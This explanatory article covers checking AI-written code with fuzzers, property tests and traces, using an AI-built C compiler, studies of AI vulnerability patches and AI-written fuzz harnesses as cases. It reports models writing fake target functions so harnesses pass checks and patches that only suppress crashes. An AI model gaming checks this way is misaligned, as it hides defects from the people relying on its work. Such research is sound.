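# Checking AI-written safety-critical software with fuzzers, property tests and execution traces

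## Fuzzers, property tests and execution traces

In an ordinary software test, a programmer picks an input, works out the right output beforehand and checks that the program produces it. A *fuzzer* is a program that instead runs another program on very many generated inputs and watches for crashes or other visible errors. A *property-based test* also generates many inputs, and checks each one against a *property*, a rule that must hold for every valid input. An *execution trace* records what a program did during a single run, in enough detail to reconstruct each step. Programmers used all three long before AI wrote code. They matter more now because AI systems produce code faster than people can read it, and the obvious way to judge a program nobody has read is by how it runs.

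### Code that nobody reads

A *coding agent* is an AI model that writes, runs and changes code by itself over many steps. According to industry reports summarised in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026* (Van Eyck, 2026), agents now open more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) than humans do at the companies furthest along in using them. In *Happiness U-Curve*, a keynote to programming-language researchers, Kim (2026) gave the example of a project, mostly in the proof language Lean, that took in 30 commits (saved batches of changes) a month, each covering 91 files and 10,400 lines. Reading one of these commits at ten lines a minute would take more than 17 hours without a break. In *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture, Khachaturov (2026) said that when the volume of code grows sharply and reviewers' capacity doesn't,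 they start to skim and approve.

Some developers have stopped reading the code their AI agents write. Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write for human readers, posted on X on 23 July 2026 that he reads none of his agents' code, because otherwise he would lose the benefit of their speed. Instead, he constrained the agents with several kinds of test, quality metrics, and checks on the tests themselves. He was still working this way in August. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, quotes posts in which Martin complains that reading slows everything down, and puts his gain in productivity at about fivefold after allowing for all the checking.

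Martin then dropped the constraints he had placed around the agents, which he called a harness (unrelated to a fuzz harness). The agents had improved so much, he wrote, that "the need for my harness was obviated"; Fowler (2026) quoted the post in *Fragments* in September. In the quoted passage, he doesn't say that he went back to reading code. His experience is hard to assess as evidence because he published no count of the bugs that got through, and Fowler found the whole series of posts frustratingly short of detail.

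In *Releasing AI-generated software* (October 2026), the programmer Mark Seemann raises the objection that no one can know whether unread code is correct, then partly withdraws it because reading code doesn't guarantee correctness either. Programmers misjudge their own code, and code review, though one of the better ways of catching bugs, still misses some. An AI-driven process would only have to beat the human one. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to that, but doesn't claim that anyone has done it yet.

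Seemann worries about the errors that remain. A shop can refund a miscalculated discount, but nobody can undo the lethal doses of radiation that patients received from the Therac-25, a treatment machine with a timing bug in its software. Somebody also has to answer for such an error. A court cannot send a language model to prison, so Seemann expects the court to look for the person who signed off the release.

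Software is *safety-critical* when its failure can kill or injure people, or do serious damage to property or the environment. The Therac-25's software met this definition. The shop's software does not, and neither, strictly, does a payments database, although its failures can be nearly as hard to reverse. Comparing AI with human programmers on safety-critical software means considering the severity of bugs as well as their number, because a process that leaves half as many bugs is no improvement if the fatal ones remain.

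Other developers disagree about how far to go. Kindel (2026), in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, reports building or upgrading five products in 120 days without seeing a line of code, and compares this to the way programmers long ago stopped inspecting the output of compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine instructions. A reader replied under the post that an AI model, unlike a compiler, is not reproducible. This matters because Kindel's routine includes deleting all the code and having an agent rewrite it from the specification. The new code may differ from the old, so earlier test results don't apply to it and every test must be run again, which takes little effort when automated.

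Osmani once advised reviewing every generated line, but *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) recommends only some review of every change, by a human or an agent, and a named person who owns the decision to ship. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) argues that nobody can hand over their understanding of a system to AI. It allows code to go unread only in proofs of concept, personal software and cyberattacks, none of which would cover a car's brake software.

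### A function that loses money

Suppose an agent has written this function, which splits a sum in whole cents among n people:

```
def split(total, n):
    share = total // n
    return [share] * n
```

The double slash is whole-number division, which drops any remainder. The last line returns a list that repeats the share n times, so 100 split four ways gives 25, 25, 25 and 25. The function has two bugs that most programmers would spot at a glance. That makes it a weak argument for leaving code unread, but it is small enough to follow every step.

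Fuzzers commonly produce raw bytes, so somebody has to write a *fuzz harness*, the small piece of code that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the function. Here the harness might read the first four bytes as the total and the next four as n. Eventually n is 0, the program tries to divide by zero and crashes, and the fuzzer reports the crash along with the input that caused it. How soon this happens depends on how the fuzzer picks its numbers. Four random bytes are all zero only once in about 4.3 billion tries, so many fuzzers deliberately try awkward values such as 0 and the largest possible number. If the harness forces n to be at least 1, the fuzzer will never find this crash.

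The same fuzzer reports nothing when it tries splitting 100 cents three ways. The function returns 33, 33 and 33 without an error, although the total is one cent short.

A property requiring the shares to add up to the total catches that. A property-based test draws a total of 100 cents and 3 people, adds up the shares, gets 99 and reports a failure. It then starts *shrinking*, which means automatically reducing a failing input to a small one that still fails. One common method halves the total, rounding up, and runs the test again after each cut. Totals of 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 all fail when split three ways. A total of 0 passes, so the tool goes back to 1 and starts reducing n, the number of people. Cutting n from 3 to 2 still gives a failure, since 1 cent split two ways comes out as 0 and 0. With one person there is never a remainder, so the test passes and shrinking stops at 1 cent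 split two ways, the smallest input that fails. A programmer can see what is wrong with that input far sooner than with 48,317,229 cents split 7,204 ways, which fails for the same reason.

The trace of the original failure has three entries:

| Step | What ran | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | call to `split` | total = 100, n = 3 |
| 2 | `share = total // n` | share = 33 |
| 3 | `return [share] * n` | result = [33, 33, 33] |

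Three times 33 is 99, and after step 2 no variable holds the remaining cent, so the division dropped it. The fix is to keep the remainder from the division and give one extra cent to that many people, which turns 33, 33, 33 into 34, 33, 33. The table is unnecessary for two lines of code, but it helps when a million steps separate the mistake from the wrong number that somebody eventually notices.

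The crash at n = 0 is a different sort of problem because arithmetic gives no right answer for dividing money among zero people. Perhaps the function should reject the input with a clear error message. Or perhaps the rest of the program already guarantees at least one person, in which case the crash report is a *false positive*, a reported failure that is not a real bug. Choosing between these requires a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do, and fuzzing cannot produce one.

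### Generators and oracles

The code that produces test inputs is the *generator*, and it determines which situations the tests reach. If a generator for the split function draws only whole-dollar amounts (multiples of 100 cents) and groups of one, two, four or five people, every amount divides evenly. The test then passes every time, even though the property is correct and the function has a bug.

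An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right. It can be a crash detector, a property, a second program or a specification. Oracles can be too weak, and the weakness is easy to miss. For example, a function meant to split money fairly among n people could give it all to the first person and still satisfy the rule that the shares add up to the total. Adding the rules that there are n shares and that no two differ by more than a cent determines the answer completely, apart from the order. Khachaturov's lecture uses addition to explain the difference between an ordinary test, which checks that 2 + 2 gives 4, and a property, which says that x + y equals y + x for all whole numbers. A function that multiplies its two inputs instead of adding them passes both.

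Kim gives an example from data processing in which the stronger property is as easy to state as the weaker one. When a table is divided into groups, its row count must be at least as large as the largest group's count, but checking this catches little. The stronger property is that the table's row count must equal the sum of the groups' counts. A system that reported 60 rows for a table made of two groups of 50 would satisfy the weaker property but fail the stronger one.

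Kim classifies testing methods in the same way. Plain fuzzers have weak oracles because they detect only crashes, hangs, exceptions and memory errors. They also tend to send invalid input, so most of the errors they find come from a program correctly rejecting it. A generator that produces only well-formed input solves this second problem but doesn't strengthen the oracle.

The industrial case behind this argument is an authorization system, software that decides who may do what. Its developers had already proved the core logic correct and wanted to test the assumptions made where that logic connected to other systems. Compared with a hand-coded generator, a new generator of well-formed inputs cut the work of building the test engine by 75%, raised coverage by 4% and found 28% more problems before release. People also wrote about 80 property checks by hand, and the team fixed every problem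 found before the system went live. These figures compare two generators, so they don't show how much the 80 properties contributed. Kim also does not describe the system as AI-written.

Sometimes the easiest oracle is another program. *Differential testing* gives two programs the same input and treats any difference in output as a possible bug. To test the split function this way, one could write a slow version that hands out cents one at a time, going round the group until the money runs out. For 100 cents and 3 people, the slow version returns 34, 33 and 33, while the split function returns 33, 33 and 33, so someone investigates. The difference doesn't show which program is wrong, and if both make the same mistake, their outputs match and the test misses the bug.

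The method suits AI-written code particularly well when an agent is rewriting something that already works. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Paul Dix on a million-line program that AI wrote and refined over a couple of months, and that now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix expects the objection that this was easy because the agents were translating from one programming language to another and had an oracle to compare against, but he thinks this undersells the achievement. Still, the method is limited because most new software has no older version to test against.

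### Coverage and planted bugs

*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches (points where the program can go one way or another) that the tests have executed. A test cannot find a bug in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a problem. But high coverage is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Splitting 100 four ways executes every line of the split function, so one passing test gives 100% coverage and misses both bugs. Kim reports something similar from work on compilers for AI models, where most of the coverage from property tests written directly by a language model was of error-handling code.

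Coverage is more useful for guiding the search for new inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a small collection of sample inputs. It repeatedly picks an input from the collection, mutates it (by changing a byte or deleting a piece, for example), and runs the program on the result while recording which code executes. If the new input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it.

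Keeping inputs that reach new code can cut the number of runs needed from billions to thousands. Suppose a payments program calls the split function only for messages that begin with the letters BILL, and checks them one letter at a time. Random guessing gets all four bytes right about once in 4.3 billion tries. Now suppose the fuzzer changes one of the four bytes at random in each run. It has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the first byte and a 1 in 256 chance of setting it to B, or 1 in 1,024 overall. When that happens, the input reaches the program's second check, which is new code, so the fuzzer keeps it. If the fuzzer continues from that input, the next letter takes about 1,024 more runs, and all four take roughly 4,000. This depends on the program checking letter by letter. If it compared all four at once, a half-right guess would reach no new code, so the fuzzer would not keep it.

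*Mutation testing* measures whether the tests would detect a wrong answer, which neither the loop nor the coverage figure does. It plants small bugs in the program and checks whether the tests catch them. (A fuzzer mutates inputs instead.) For example, suppose the planted bug deletes the line in the repaired split function that hands out the leftover cents. A suite whose only test splits 100 four ways still passes, so the bug survives. The add-up property catches it as soon as the generator draws a sum that does not divide evenly. The mutation score is the fraction of planted bugs that the tests catch. Goldsmith argues for relying on it because a program computes it, so nobody can exaggerate it. But planted bugs are usually small slips, such as a reversed comparison or a missing line, and a suite can catch all of them and still miss a requirement that everyone forgot.

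### How much a clean run proves

Even an exhaustive execution trace covers only one run of a program, not the other runs it could have made. With four bytes each for the total and n, the split function has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 580 years to test them all. Larger programs can have even more possible runs, because the same input can lead to different runs depending on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. The Therac-25's fault depended on timing in this way. *Deterministic simulation* runs a whole system under a controlled clock, network and disk, so that developers can repeat any run exactly. This makes a failure reproducible once somebody has found it, but does not reduce the number of possible runs.

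Khachaturov makes the same reservation about testing in general, rating its reliability as high with a footnote that limits the rating to tested paths. Nobody can test everything, but a simple statistical rule, the *rule of three*, can be used to work out what a large number of passing tests establishes.

Call the unknown failure rate p, so that a randomly drawn input fails with probability p and passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the chance that N of them all pass is (1 − p)^N. A high failure rate makes a clean sheet unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sheet would turn up only one time in twenty:

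(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So N · p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/N

A thousand passing tests therefore put the bound at about 3 failures per thousand inputs (the exact figure is 2.99), and a million put it at 3 per million. If the true rate were higher, that many passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A bound of one in a billion, which is about the size of the targets used in aviation, requires three billion independent tests without a failure.

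The 3/N bound assumes independent runs, but a coverage-guided fuzzer builds each input from earlier ones, favoring those that reached new code. Its runs are therefore not independent, and the bound does not apply to them as it stands. Any change to the program also resets N to zero, because the earlier passes tested a different program. This makes the bound hard to use when agents rewrite code many times a day.

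The generator imposes the tightest limit, since p is the failure rate for inputs drawn the way the generator draws them. Three million passing tests on whole-dollar amounts and groups of one, two, four or five correctly put the bound on p for the unrepaired split function at one in a million for those inputs. But the same function loses money about 71% of the time when the tests draw arbitrary amounts in cents and groups of one to ten people, with each size equally likely.

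The oracle also matters, because p counts only the failures that the oracle can detect. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, describes having an agent turn acceptance tests into a script that checks the application without calling the language model again. The verdict therefore cannot be a hallucination, but Bouchery concedes that it is only as good as the test. With a crash detector as the only oracle, the unrepaired function passes all of a million runs on arbitrary amounts and groups of one to ten. The rule of three then gives a bound of three crashes per million runs, but the function loses money in about 710,000 of them.

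## A C compiler written by AI and tested with random programs

A crash detector misses the most serious compiler failures. When a compiler crashes, the programmer sees the error and nothing ships. A *miscompilation* is worse because the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that doesn't do what the source code specifies. The programmer can't find the bug by reading the source code, since the mistake is only in the compiled program.

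Much safety-critical software depends on C compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives pacemaker firmware as an example. It also points out that a faulty compiler could undermine Airbus's work to verify its fly-by-wire code, which carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

### Sixteen agents and their tests

In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini's account of how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the task, merged its changes with everyone else's and moved on to the next. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000. The result, Claude's C Compiler (CCC), could build the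 Linux kernel for three families of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, the long-established free compiler.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. Agents work to pass whatever tests they are given, so he thinks the tests must be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that used GCC as an oracle. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with CCC had not triggered the bug. If it broke, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed the search. With this test, different agents could work on different bugs.

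CCC still needed GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on PC processors, and the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. By the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked. Lattner (2026), quoted by Willison, likens CCC to "a competent textbook implementation" in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner created LLVM, the framework behind Clang, GCC's main open-source rival.

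An outsider's handwritten tests found little wrong with the output of programs compiled by CCC. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* compared the two compilers on small programs that tested memory layout, macros and floating-point arithmetic. The outputs matched, down to the last decimal digit in the floating-point test. But people who write tests by hand or put together fixed test suites mostly use the kind of code they are used to seeing.

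### Writing valid C at random

Csmith and YARPGen generate whole C programs at random. Both come from John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah, and according to Regehr (2026) each has found many hundreds of compiler bugs. Unlike plain fuzzers, both produce only input that follows the rules of C.

Csmith first generates some data types, then writes a function piece by piece. At each point it picks a kind of statement or expression from a table of probabilities, and picks again if C doesn't allow that choice there (for example, a `continue` outside a loop). It fills in variables, creating new ones as needed. If the new code calls a function that doesn't exist yet, Csmith writes that function before continuing. After each addition it runs a set of safety checks, and discards the new code if they fail. Finally, it adds a main function that runs the generated code, combines the values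 of the global variables into a single number (a checksum), and prints it.

Most of Csmith's complexity is in its safety checks. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of *undefined behavior*, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, for which a compiler may produce any result. For another 52 kinds of behavior, the compiler may choose among several results. Two correct compilers can produce different results for a program that does any of these things, so a difference would not prove that either has a bug. Csmith therefore tracks where each pointer may point and wraps risky arithmetic in small functions that check the numbers first.

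Csmith cannot predict the checksum, so it relies on differential testing, which compares the checksums obtained with several compilers. If they differ, the compiler in the minority is probably wrong. This majority vote would fail if compilers shared a mistake, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. YARPGen needs no second compiler because it effectively has a built-in interpreter that works out what each program should print.

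Both tools cover only part of the language. In 2011, Csmith left out strings, floating-point numbers, dynamic memory allocation, unions, recursion and function pointers.

### Compilers written by people

The compilers first tested with Csmith were all written by people. In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, and several were routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems. The random programs hardly increased coverage of GCC or LLVM over the existing test suites, but they found bugs those suites had missed.

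The most interesting target was CompCert, a compiler whose developers had mathematically proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The proof did not cover the front end, the part that reads the source code, and Csmith found six miscompilations there. In one, CompCert treated the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the processor set no limit on a number that had to fit into 16 bits. Csmith found optimizer bugs in every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert. About six CPU-years of testing found no miscompilations in the development version of early 2011.

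### Find, shrink, repair, repeat

In the first random tests of CCC, reported in an issue on the project's GitHub, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. For comparison, Yang and colleagues had run a million Csmith programs through 21 releases of GCC and LLVM. The worst release miscompiled 7.5% of them, and every other release miscompiled less than 1%.

In March 2026 Regehr tested CCC for miscompilations by running it in a loop with YARPGen. YARPGen generated a program, CCC compiled it, and if the compiled program printed a different number from the one YARPGen predicted, CCC had miscompiled it. He then shrank each failing program, typically to a few lines, with a tool called C-Vise.

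Next, Regehr gave the shrunken program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to fix CCC and add a regression test, which fails if the bug comes back. Codex could use GCC and LLVM for reference, but Regehr, who says he is not a Rust programmer, gave it no other guidance. When the fix appeared to work, he went back to YARPGen to look for the next bug.

The loop broke down once, when a badly reduced program contained undefined behavior. No output CCC produced for that program could be incorrect, but Codex tried to fix the false positive anyway and, in Regehr's words, went "badly wrong". Regehr noticed easily enough and threw the work away, but the loop needed someone who could recognize the problem.

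### One wrong division

The heart of one of the shrunken programs is a single division:

```
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b;
b = a / (long)3;
```

The variable `a` is an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. A signed 32-bit integer stops at 2,147,483,647 because half of its values are negative. The expression `(long)3` is the number 3 as a signed 64-bit integer. C widens `a` to 64 bits before dividing, which keeps its value the same, so the answer is 1,119,164,001 after dropping the remainder.

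CCC got this wrong. Regehr doesn't say which of the 11 fixes corrected the error, but one of Codex's summaries closely matches it. Processors divide slowly, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a faster calculation. CCC had a shortcut that works only for values that fit into a signed 32-bit integer, and it wrongly marked many unsigned values as fitting. The value of `a` is more than a billion too large to fit.

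The usual form of this shortcut shows how a division can go wrong. To divide x by 3, the program multiplies it by 1,431,655,766, which is (2^32 + 2)/3. It then divides by 2^32 and rounds down, which a processor can do cheaply by dropping the last 32 bits. Before rounding, the result is

x/3 + 2x/(3 · 2^32)

The second term is an error, which is less than one third as long as x is below 2^31. The fractional part of x/3 is 0, 1/3 or 2/3, so adding less than one third never reaches the next whole number, and rounding down gives the right answer. For `a`, however, x/3 is about 1,119,164,001.67 and the error is about 0.52. Their sum is about 1,119,164,002.19, which rounds down to 1,119,164,002, one more than the correct answer.

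In this form, the shortcut fails only for values of 2^31 or more that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, or about one unsigned value in six. A hand-written test that divides 100 by 3 would pass. So would a test of the obvious edge case, the largest unsigned value, because it is a multiple of 3. A generator that picks large numbers at random soon hits a value that fails.

Nine of the other ten bugs also involved the sign or width of integers. The tenth could make a program branch on the wrong value. Regehr describes the bugs as mostly the mistakes of someone who writes a C compiler without reading the standard closely, and doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. According to Codex's summaries, seven of the 11 were in steps meant to simplify or speed up the compiled program, yet the compiler's output is less efficient than unoptimized GCC's.

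### Two nights without a miscompilation

After the 11 fixes, Regehr ran YARPGen overnight. It generated about 200,000 programs, and CCC miscompiled none of them. He then ran Csmith for a night, again with about 200,000 programs and no miscompilations. At the original failure rates, CCC would have miscompiled roughly 9,900 of the YARPGen programs and 27,700 of the Csmith programs.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/200,000, or 15 miscompilations per million programs, for each generator. The rule suits this case better than it suits coverage-guided fuzzing because both tools generate each program from scratch. The Csmith bound may be slightly too low, since in 2011 about a tenth of Csmith's programs apparently never finished, and a program that doesn't finish prints no checksum to compare. If that still held, only about 180,000 runs would count and the bound would be 17 per million.

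Either bound is below the rates that Yang and colleagues measured for GCC, where no release from 3.0 to 4.5 miscompiled fewer than 54 programs per million. This doesn't make the repaired CCC a better compiler than the GCC of 2010, because CCC has almost no optimizer. Yang and colleagues tested GCC at five optimization settings, and most of the bugs that random testing finds in production compilers are in their optimizers.

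The night of Csmith testing is the stronger evidence of the two. Regehr had found all 11 bugs with YARPGen, so Codex had no chance to patch CCC around particular Csmith programs. The 11 fixes were enough to make CCC look correct on the part of C that the two generators cover. Regehr says it could easily have turned out to be hopelessly specialized for the tests its agents had worked against.

Regehr has no doubt that CCC has more bugs outside that part. He doesn't report rerunning the torture tests or the Linux build after the repairs, which would have been useful because Carlini had found that bug fixes often broke working features. The experiment also had unusually good support, since GCC and LLVM could give a trustworthy answer for almost any C program and Codex's training data included many C compilers.

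Regehr didn't read the fixes either. He says he doesn't know whether they are good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and adds, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler."

### Patches that only stop the crash

Codex's patches impressed Regehr, who had half expected them to be clumsy. Larger studies of AI repair, which did check whether the repairs were correct, are less encouraging. They concern security vulnerabilities, mostly in human-written software, so their success rates may not carry over to bugs like CCC's.

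A group at Georgia Tech tested ten combinations of agent and model for Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), some using GPT-5.3 Codex, the model behind Regehr's repairs. The agents had to fix 63 crashes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, DARPA. Each agent had up to three attempts per crash. After each attempt, a script compiled the patched program, ran the project's own tests and replayed the input that had caused the crash.

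The team then reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes, compared with 33 for an agent from 2025. But about 20% of their patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest combination's. Of the 145 wrong patches, 55 changed something the program was supposed to do and 38 treated a symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the mistake was a miscount that overran it. Some patches did both. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

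*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked AI-written patches mostly by fuzzing and differential testing instead of reading them. It gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks. When fuzzers generated more inputs that triggered the same bug, its patches withstood all of them in only 81.7% of the tasks. The patched programs also had to behave like a correctly repaired version on harmless inputs and pass the project's tests. Only 59.2% of the patches met every requirement, and for 67 of the tasks no agent produced a patch that did.

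The 59.2% would probably be higher for ordinary bugs, because Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause was away from where the program crashed. They also moved the old bugs into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code, after finding that about a quarter of the agents' patches on an existing benchmark closely matched the developers' published fix, a sign that the models may have memorized it.

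One of their examples from that older benchmark is a compiler bug. In mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, a compiler translates the program into bytecode, which a second component runs. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler must pack them into an array, but because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes didn't. The second component then treated a loose argument as the array and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the number, while the AI agent added a check, at the point of the crash, that the argument was an array. This stopped the crash, but the compiler still produced wrong bytecode. If the first argument happened to be an array, the program kept running on the wrong data without an error.

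1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports much lower success rates. The password-manager company had two models try to patch six recent vulnerabilities whose fixes involved several files, functions or code paths. Of 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly and 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved. The other 53.9% failed to fix it, added a new vulnerability or did both. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models were given carefully checked guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong.

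Trail of Bits, a security firm, called this benchmark misleading. According to Wheeler's (2026) summary of the criticism in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. The firm counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) that blocked the supplied exploit, but acknowledged that this figure greatly overstates how many vulnerabilities were repaired. Trail of Bits was not neutral, because it was OpenAI's partner in a patching initiative that 1Password had criticized. Hussain (2026) notes this in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, which also attacks the 1Password paper for careless errors.

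The grading looks like a more serious weakness than the prompts. In the full paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain that the two models under test graded their own and each other's patches. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the paper section by section, these grades agreed with human review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, the official fix used as the answer key had its own bug. By the post's count, 248 patches repeated this bug, and the graders caught 24 of them.

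The 26% is therefore an unreliable estimate, even for those six vulnerabilities. PatchBench's drop from 97.2% to 59.2% is better evidence because it comes from running the patched programs. It also suggests why Regehr's method may have worked as well as it did. YARPGen kept generating new programs after each repair, so a patch that only suppressed one symptom would probably have failed again before morning.

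## Fuzz harnesses written by AI for open-source libraries

Regehr could test CCC without a fuzz harness because a compiler reads its input from a file. A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, so a fuzzer can't test it until someone writes a harness. The harness has to turn raw bytes into arguments, call the functions in an order that the library allows, and release the memory afterwards.

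Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed important open-source projects for free since 2016. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2026) reports that by May 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. OSS-Fuzz identifies bugs mainly by detecting crashes, with the help of *sanitizers*, which are checks that a compiler adds to a program to stop it as soon as it misuses memory. Without them, a program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data) often keeps running without crashing.

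OSS-Fuzz was short of harnesses. In August 2023 Google reported that the service reached only about 30% of the average project's code, and that adding harnesses looked like the best way to reach more. But each harness is specific to its project, and the maintainers who would have to write them are often volunteers. Google estimated that a good set for one small library would take a person at least a day, and that covering all of the roughly 1,000 projects would take several years. Google pays for harnesses that cover at least half of a project's code, but Görz and colleagues found that only about a third of projects had that much coverage.

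### Google's pipeline

In 2023 Google began using language models to write the missing harnesses. A tool called Fuzz Introspector first picks out code that the existing harnesses barely reach. A script puts this code into a prompt, along with information about the project, and the model writes a harness. The script tries to compile the harness and, if that fails, sends the error messages back to the model for another attempt. Once the harness compiles, the script runs it and checks whether coverage has gone up. Any crash then needs *triage*, which means working out whether the library or the harness is at fault.

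At first, the harnesses didn't compile. After several rounds of work on the prompts, coverage rose by 1.5 to 31 percentage points in the projects Google tried. The biggest gain was in tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, where coverage went from 38% to 69%.

By late 2024 the models were also running the harnesses, correcting obvious mistakes and triaging crashes. Google reported that AI-written harnesses had covered more than 370,000 lines of code that fuzzing had not reached before, in 272 C and C++ projects (about 1,360 lines per project), and had found 26 vulnerabilities. That is few compared with the over 11,000 vulnerabilities OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix by then, but these projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the 26, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and the existing human-written harnesses could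 not have found it.

Another bug was in cJSON, in a function that already had a human-written harness. Google explains that a harness can execute every line of a function and still miss a bug that appears only under certain settings. A second harness for the same function may therefore be worth having even if it adds no coverage.

The cost has since fallen considerably. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes agents that start from a library's source code and set up, run and improve the fuzzing campaign without human help. On 20 C and C++ libraries, the agents cost an average of $3.17 per library and reached 45.1% more branches than the OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Harnesses that compile and reach a lot of code are now cheap, but they may not be correct.

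### Harnesses that test nothing

A harness can pass every automatic check without testing the library. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, asked four models to write harnesses for 85 functions in human-written C projects. To pass, a harness had to compile, call the function under test, run for 60 seconds without crashing and increase coverage. When the models couldn't find the definitions they needed, some wrote a fake version of the function inside the harness, which then compiled and passed by calling the fake instead of the library's function.

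The table shows how many harnesses passed before the researchers added a check for fakes, first when the models had very little information about the project and then when they had header files and examples of the function in use.

| Model | Passed, little information | Of these, fake | Passed, with examples | Of these, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 6 | 64 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56 | 10 | 70 | 5 |
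| Qwen3-Coder | 57 | 13 | 64 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61 | 24 | 70 | 23 |

Given little information, DeepSeek looked like the best of the four, but after excluding fake harnesses it was the worst, with 37 real ones. Carlini worried that the CCC agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests allowed it, and the same concern applies here to the tests themselves.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then built HarnessAgent, which gives the model tools for looking up definitions and examples, sorts compilation errors by cause, and rejects any harness that defines its own function with the target's name. They tested it with GPT-5 Mini on 243 functions, each from a different project. Within three attempts, it produced an acceptable harness for 87% of the 65 C functions and 81% of the 178 C++ functions, compared with 69% and 64% for the best earlier tool. Turning off the check for redefined targets lowered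 HarnessAgent's success rate by 12 percentage points for C and 18 for C++, because the model was no longer told to try again.

These success rates come from a one-minute trial. When the team ran the harnesses for an hour each, 75% increased coverage of the target function, but 12.5% never reached it. A harness also fails the trial if it exposes a real bug within the first minute, because the program crashes.

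### Crashes that are the harness's fault

LibRaw, a library for reading raw photographs, has an internal function that decodes part of an image. The function expects a data structure that other parts of the library have already filled in with the number of tiles in the image and where each one is stored in memory, and it doesn't check that structure. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-written harness that passes the function up to 2,048 random bytes instead. The function reads a meaningless tile count, looks for the tiles at a meaningless address, and crashes. If every real caller fills in the structure properly, this crash can't happen in normal use.

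Such false positives outnumber real bugs. Amusuo and colleagues tested Google's pipeline on 1,555 functions from 336 projects in mid-2025. The AI-written harnesses caused 5,080 crashes, and the pipeline's own triage agent attributed about 70% of them to the harness. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar share of false crashes when they ran HarnessAgent on 11 libraries. Its 1,854 harnesses, each fuzzed for an hour, found 15 real bugs and caused 43 false crashes. The false crashes came from harnesses that skipped a setup step, freed memory the library was still using, or passed arguments that made no sense. Results varied a lot between libraries. In libpcap, which captures network traffic, the harnesses caused nine false crashes and found no real bugs.

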